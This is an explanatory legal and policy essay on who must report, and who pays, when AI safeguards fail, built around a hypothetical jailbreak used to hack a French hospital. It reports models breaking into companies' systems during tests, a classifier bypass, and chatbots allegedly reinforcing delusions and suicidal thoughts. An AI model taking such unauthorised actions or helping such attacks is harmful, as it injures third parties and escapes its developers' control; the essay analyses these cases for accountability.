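Suppose that in February 2027 a user finds a prompt that gets past the classifiers on an American company's frontier model. A cloud provider runs the model and keeps the conversations to itself, as Amazon does with Fable 5. The user directs the model through a break-in at a French hospital, copies patient records and forces the hospital to cancel operations for two days, but nobody dies. The cloud provider's reviewers find the conversations on February 1 and tell the developer on February 15.

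| Regime | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does this event count? | Who can order withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, as provider | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Five days after learning of its model's involvement, so February 20 | Yes | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Probably not | Nobody under this law |
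| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after it has reason to believe an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Probably not | Nobody under this law on safety grounds |
| Executive order of June 2 | Nobody | Nobody | None | No duty to report | Nobody under this order |

In the two states, the main category of reportable harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. In this case a person directed the attack, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report even if the attack had caused $2 billion in damage. Lawyers might dispute that argument if the user typed one sentence and left the model to do the rest, as people increasingly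 do.

The EU's rules cover the event, but the developer's reporting period doesn't start until February 15. None of the four regimes required the cloud provider to report what its reviewers had found two weeks earlier. Signatories to the EU code must tell customers and other third parties how to report incidents to them, which is some help, but the code doesn't require those parties to report. Europe's data protection law places a stricter duty on the victim. The hospital must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that somebody took patient records.

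None of these rules clearly requires anyone to warn a second hospital that the attacker may be targeting. OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. Lehane wants the law to require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach during development or evaluation. This requirement would have covered Hugging Face but wouldn't cover either hospital, because a customer carried out the attack with a model already on sale.

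### Does the EU's law reach internal tests?

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, the European Commission was in talks with both developers, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It was unclear whether the AI Act applied. MLex (2026) describes an exemption for "research, testing and development" of models that aren't on the market, and reports that some lawmakers and legal experts wanted the law updated to cover such risks.

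The exemption best fits OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, and poorly fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using when it took part in the attack. The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. OpenAI could reply that it planned an isolated test and never meant the models to reach a real company. That may be a good defence against an accusation of illegal testing, but it is a weak argument for being exempt from reporting a real break-in. Signatories to the Code also promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

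Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations could settle how far the exemption goes. If it covers everything before a sale, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally, with its classifiers off, with fewer duties than it would have when selling a well-protected product. California's legislators partly avoided this problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage the risks of internal use. But they defined an incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, might not have required a report.

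### Export controls as a safety tool

In June 2026 no US law let the government order a developer to repair a classifier, so it used export controls. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, describes the restriction as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require one named company to get a licence without writing a general rule. This route appeals to officials because it is fast. They restricted both models within hours of calling Anthropic, while the Commission's sequence of evaluation, dialogue and request would almost certainly have taken longer.

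But the order restricted users by nationality, which was the wrong criterion because the bypass would have worked for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though its vetted users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and so gained nothing from a way past Fable 5's classifier.

Export controls are better suited to keeping a model from a foreign government than to responding to a safeguard failure, for which they have no obvious end point. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that US approval of frontier models lacked a set process. Congress could provide one by letting a regulator issue a short emergency order that named the safeguard at fault, set the test for restoring access, and expired unless the regulator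 justified extending it. Such an order could be nearly as fast as an export control, and a developer could challenge the reasons for it in court.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would give the federal government clearer powers, as Transformer reported in early December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. They would also leave stricter state laws in place, unlike a bipartisan draft described by the law firm Pillsbury in June, which would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

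Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would matter more than any particular rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before an advanced model is released. A developer would have to convince someone outside the company that its safeguards work, which neither California nor the EU requires.

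The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some of their models' actions and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Because these evaluators would have a legal right of access, they wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. METR admits that such dependence has influenced what it publishes. The evaluators could also monitor models that never go on sale, over which the EU's powers are in doubt.

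Government evaluators would need skills that AI companies pay a great deal for, and they would answer to politicians who may be in a dispute with the company, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon. Evaluators at the developer's office also wouldn't see flags that a cloud provider had left unread unless their authority extended to the provider. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Any of the three proposals that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

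Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want federal rules. Anthropic asks for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI's Lehane wants requirements for the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems, and hopes that Congress will eventually adopt the safeguards that states have in common. A single national standard would also benefit OpenAI, since it is cheaper to follow than several. That makes the wording of any standard worth checking closely, though it isn't a reason to reject the idea.

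### Developers or deployers?

One reason to place these duties on developers is that they control the refusals and classifiers and can repair them for every customer at once. Another is that there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can get to know each of them, whereas thousands of businesses build on their models. If the duties fell on one of those businesses, such as a pharmacy, it would have to vouch for a classifier it has never seen.

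One reason to regulate deployers is that, as Wang points out, they know the local facts. If regulators punish only the developer, the developer has a reason to block database work for everyone or to demand more of its customers' private records. Deployers may also learn of the harm first. When a model's weights are open, a regulator that wants the model switched off has to go to the companies that host it.

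Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, suggest dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. Developers would keep most of the present duties because they control most of the layers, but cloud providers, which current rules for frontier models largely overlook, would also have duties. Their review of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

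In the hospital case, a cloud provider that runs the classifiers and reviews the flags would have to report a serious bypass to both the developer and the regulator, with the deadline counted from the day its own reviewers found it. The AI Act already requires something similar of deployers of high-risk systems, who must immediately inform the provider when they identify a serious incident. If the same rule had applied to the cloud provider, the developer could have started repairing its classifier on February 1.

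## Civil liability when a safeguard fails

Fines go to the government, so a hospital that loses money in a break-in usually has to sue whoever was at fault to get it back. The attacker may be abroad or penniless, so the hospital's lawyers will consider suing the companies whose layers failed.

In the United States, such claims fall under tort law, which covers wrongful harm even when the parties have no contract. The rules vary by state, and judges developed most of them long before AI existed.

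### What the hospital has to prove

The usual claim is negligence. The hospital must show that a company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. It must show that each of these is more likely true than not.

People generally have a duty not to create unreasonable risks by their own actions, but no duty to protect strangers from other people. A developer that sells a model capable of hacking has arguably created a risk, while one that only notices a threat in a user's messages is closer to a bystander.

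Courts often judge breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose a better classifier would cost a developer $400,000 a year, including the cost of wrongly blocked requests, and would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million break-in from 9% to 3%. It would prevent an average of $600,000 of harm a year, so going without it would be careless. If it cut the chance only to 7%, it would prevent an average of $200,000 a year, and a careful developer could decide against it.

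To prove causation, the hospital normally has to show that the break-in wouldn't have happened without the company's failure. A developer could reply that the attacker would have got the same help from another model, as Anthropic's eight-model test suggested after the June bypass. The developer couldn't avoid liability just by showing that a cloud provider's monitoring also failed, because a harm can have several causes. If either failure alone would have let the attacker in, neither meets the ordinary test for causation, but courts usually count both as causes.

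Many states don't allow damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. A patient injured because a hospital's systems were down would therefore have a stronger claim than a hospital that only lost revenue.

### When a crime breaks the chain

A defendant can also argue that somebody else's crime was the real cause. Courts accept this argument if the crime was too unexpected to hold the defendant responsible. They reject it if the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime, as when a security guard leaves a warehouse unlocked and a thief walks in.

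In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a tenant sued her landlord after an intruder attacked her in a hallway. The building had a doorman when she moved in, but the landlord had since let that protection lapse despite a series of crimes in the building. The court held that the landlord had a duty to take reasonable steps against such attacks. A developer that loosened a classifier while attackers were actively using its model would be in a similar position, although a landlord has a closer relationship with a tenant than a developer has with an unrelated victim, such as a hospital attacked with the model.

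The argument from crime is therefore weak for a developer whose classifier exists to stop hacking. It is stronger if the attacker used the model in a way nobody had foreseen, or if the model's help was so ordinary that the developer had no reason to block it.

### How a published safeguard looks in court

Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block would help the company show that it had taken care, but the hospital could use the same list to show that Anthropic had foreseen the attack. If the list includes ransomware and the classifier failed to block it, the hospital also has a written standard to measure the failure against, though missing a target isn't automatically negligent.

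Matching competitors' safeguards isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have brought a weather warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Federal courts and most state courts don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. If Anthropic retrained its classifier after the hospital attack, the hospital couldn't cite the retraining as proof of negligence. But the rule doesn't cover repairs made before the attack. A plaintiff could use a fix issued in July to show that the developer knew of a weakness that an attacker exploited again in September.

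A developer might want to publish less because of these rules, but doing so would probably help it little. A plaintiff can demand internal documents during a lawsuit, and a company that knew of a danger and kept quiet looks worse to a jury than one that disclosed it.

### Garcia and the company behind the app

Under product liability law, a victim may need to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service.

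The most detailed ruling on civil liability when a chatbot's safeguards fail is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on the app. The judge let nearly all the claims proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what the companies did.

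The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction helps people who sue over safeguard layers, because leaving out an age check or a classifier is a design choice. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that at such an early stage. Mondaq describes the product question as still open, which is fair for American law as a whole, since one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

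Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the app's founders had built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google later supplied technology and specialised computing that the app couldn't have existed without. The judge held that Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component if this was true. The judge also contrasted Google's tailored services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court had rejected a claim that Twitter aided terrorists by running a platform that anyone could use. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider that runs a model's classifiers and reviews its flags is more exposed to liability than one that only rents out computers.

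The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. The evidence for Google's knowledge included warnings from its own researchers. Garcia also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021 on safety grounds, so Google's caution about its own product became part of the case against it. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge couldn't yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to fix the problem, and that this evidence might have changed the result.

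Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's denial that it created or managed "any component part" of the app. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they settled four other cases as well. The families avoided a trial, but no court will now decide in these cases whether Google was liable as the maker of a component.

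### The suits against OpenAI

In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that the number of harm suits against OpenAI and Microsoft could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). California had already grouped twelve cases together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In one of these cases, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the family of a 23-year-old who died by suicide alleges negligence and defective design (McGuireWoods, 2025).

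Several of the disputes concern a particular layer. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of a 16-year-old, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That figure is evidence that the model's safety training worked to some extent, but his parents could also use it to ask why a system that detected danger 100 times never triggered a stronger response.

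Some of the victims never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old killed by her son, allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. They are suing both OpenAI and Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. A second suit, in federal court, concerns the son's suicide. In April 2026 the federal judge declined to pause that suit while the state case continued, the Daily Journal (2026) reported, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was at fault.

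Lawsuits over two shootings show how monitoring can increase a company's legal risk. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, because OpenAI's reviewers had read that attacker's conversations. Survivors allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)).

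Courts have not settled whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can argue that it has no such relationship with any of them. If courts impose the duty only on companies that read flagged conversations, a developer could reduce its legal risk by reading fewer. A duty to monitor conversations reasonably would avoid that incentive.

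A lawsuit can also produce results before anyone decides who was at fault. A woman who said her former partner used ChatGPT to plan threats asked a San Francisco judge to keep his account blocked. The judge agreed and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. British Columbia asked for the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations without success, and may hope for a similar order for them.

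On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also call some guardrails easy to circumvent and cite the Hugging Face incident. It also reports that Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

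These state suits could affect bundled releases more than the private ones. A state accusing a company of deceiving consumers usually doesn't have to prove that a particular layer's failure caused a particular death, because the alleged wrong is the safety claim itself. The states want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). If they win, judges in several states could each decide what ChatGPT's layers must do.

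### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

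Whether software is a product is disputed in the United States, but the directive treats it as one, even when customers only access it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so a developer that advertises strong safeguards may have to meet a higher standard. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. That would clearly cover a safety filter sold separately, and might cover a classifier sold as part of a model.

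Under the old rules, a company could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Now it is responsible for software defects as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control, as heise's *Software providers beware* explains. Anthropic can update Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so it could be liable if a bad update introduces a defect or if it fails to issue an update that would fix one. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

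If a company builds a defective model into its app, an injured user can claim compensation from both the company and the model's developer. Each is liable for the full amount, and they settle their shares between themselves. Neither owes the victim less because a criminal exploited the defect.

Victims often can't see how a classifier works, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

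The directive leaves out many of the losses that a broken safeguard would cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

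The French hospital in the earlier example could therefore recover nothing under the directive for two days of cancelled operations. A patient whose records the attacker copied couldn't claim under it either, though data protection law might help. A patient whose condition worsened because of a cancelled operation could claim under the directive. The hospital would have to rely on national rules about fault. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to make such claims easier in cases involving AI.

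It is also unclear how the directive treats bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed a harmful health tip. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. A developer could argue that a dangerous answer is information, and an injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas in it.

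### Dividing $10 million

Suppose an attacker uses an AI coding tool to break into an American hospital, causing $10 million in compensable losses. The deployer, which made the tool, had ignored signs that an account was stolen. The cloud seller had not read a flag. The model developer had known about the jailbreak for a month but had not fixed its classifier. The police never find the attacker. A jury assigns 40% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the developer, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the cloud seller.

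Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full amount from any of them, and those who pay then divide the cost in proportion to their fault.

| | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | 40% | Owes $4 million, pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Developer | 30% | $3 million | $5 million |
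| Deployer | 20% | $2 million | $3.33 million |
| Cloud seller | 10% | $1 million | $1.67 million |
| Hospital recovers | | $6 million | $10 million |

Under the first rule, the hospital's recovery depends on how much fault the jury assigns to the attacker. If the jury had assigned the attacker 80% of the fault, the hospital would have recovered only $2 million. Under the second rule, it would still have recovered all $10 million.

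American states use different versions and combinations of these rules. California, for example, applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering. Some states don't let a careless defendant reduce its share by comparing its fault with that of a deliberate wrongdoer. That approach suits failed safeguards, since a company whose job was to keep attackers out shouldn't owe less because the attacker's conduct was especially bad.

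Under joint liability, the parties that can pay must cover the share of a party that can't. If the deployer could pay only $1 million, the developer would pay $6.75 million and the cloud seller $2.25 million, although the jury found the cloud seller only 10% at fault. Under several liability, the hospital would bear the deployer's shortfall and recover $5 million, even though it is the only one of the four that did nothing wrong.

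### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Contracts can move the loss again through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Anthropic's terms already require this of business customers whose use breaks its rules. If the deployer had given the developer a broad indemnity, the developer could try to pass on its $5 million under joint liability, leaving the deployer to pay $8.33 million. But many courts require clear wording before they let a company use an indemnity to cover its own carelessness. The indemnity is also worth little if the deployer has only $1 million.

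A liability cap, by contrast, limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. If the deployer's contract capped the cloud seller's liability at a year's fees of $200,000, the deployer might not be able to recover more than that, though the cap wouldn't bind the hospital. The EU directive goes further and bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people by contract, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

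These terms can put the cost on the party least able to prevent the harm. A small deployer can't fix a developer's classifier, but it may have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the model.

Insurance often determines who pays first. The hospital's cyber policy might cover much of the loss, and the insurer could then sue the other companies in the hospital's place. An insurer can also set conditions, such as stronger logins or an outside test of the classifier, and charge customers more if they don't meet them.

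Insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. A universal jailbreak could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, so a single flaw could lead to many claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A deployer may therefore discover after an accident that its general policy doesn't cover the model. Product Law Perspective advises companies to check that their insurance reflects the wider range of parties liable under the EU directive.

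### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That would usually be the developer for a weak classifier, the cloud seller for an unread flag, and the deployer for an agent with too many permissions. The rule works well when one party's precaution was clearly the cheapest. In the $10 million example, each of the three companies could have taken a precaution, and a court would need expensive expert evidence to decide which was cheapest.

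Strict liability for developers would avoid much of that work. A developer would have to pay for certain harms however careful it had been, as companies that use explosives often do. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would then have to account for the harm that remains even with good safeguards. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care can leave that remaining risk with the public.

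There are two serious objections to making the developer pay for everything. It gives the developer a reason to refuse useful but risky customers, and deployers less reason to be careful. And a company worth $1 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, so the threat of liability has little extra effect beyond the first billion. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed instead that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where a company risked a catastrophe it could not have paid for.

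A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they follow an approved standard. It gives them certainty and a reason to adopt safeguards early, but the standard can fall behind new attacks, much as tugboat operators were slow to adopt radios. A fairer version would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut by showing that the developer knew the safeguard was broken. Protection should also depend on how well the safeguards perform when measured, since a developer can have every layer on a checklist and still run a poor classifier.

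Bills in Congress reflect all these approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, as long as the developers publish certain information about their models.

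The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act covers models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could use such a rule after a model escaped from a test. The hospital probably couldn't, because the attacker intended the break-in and the model did what it was asked.
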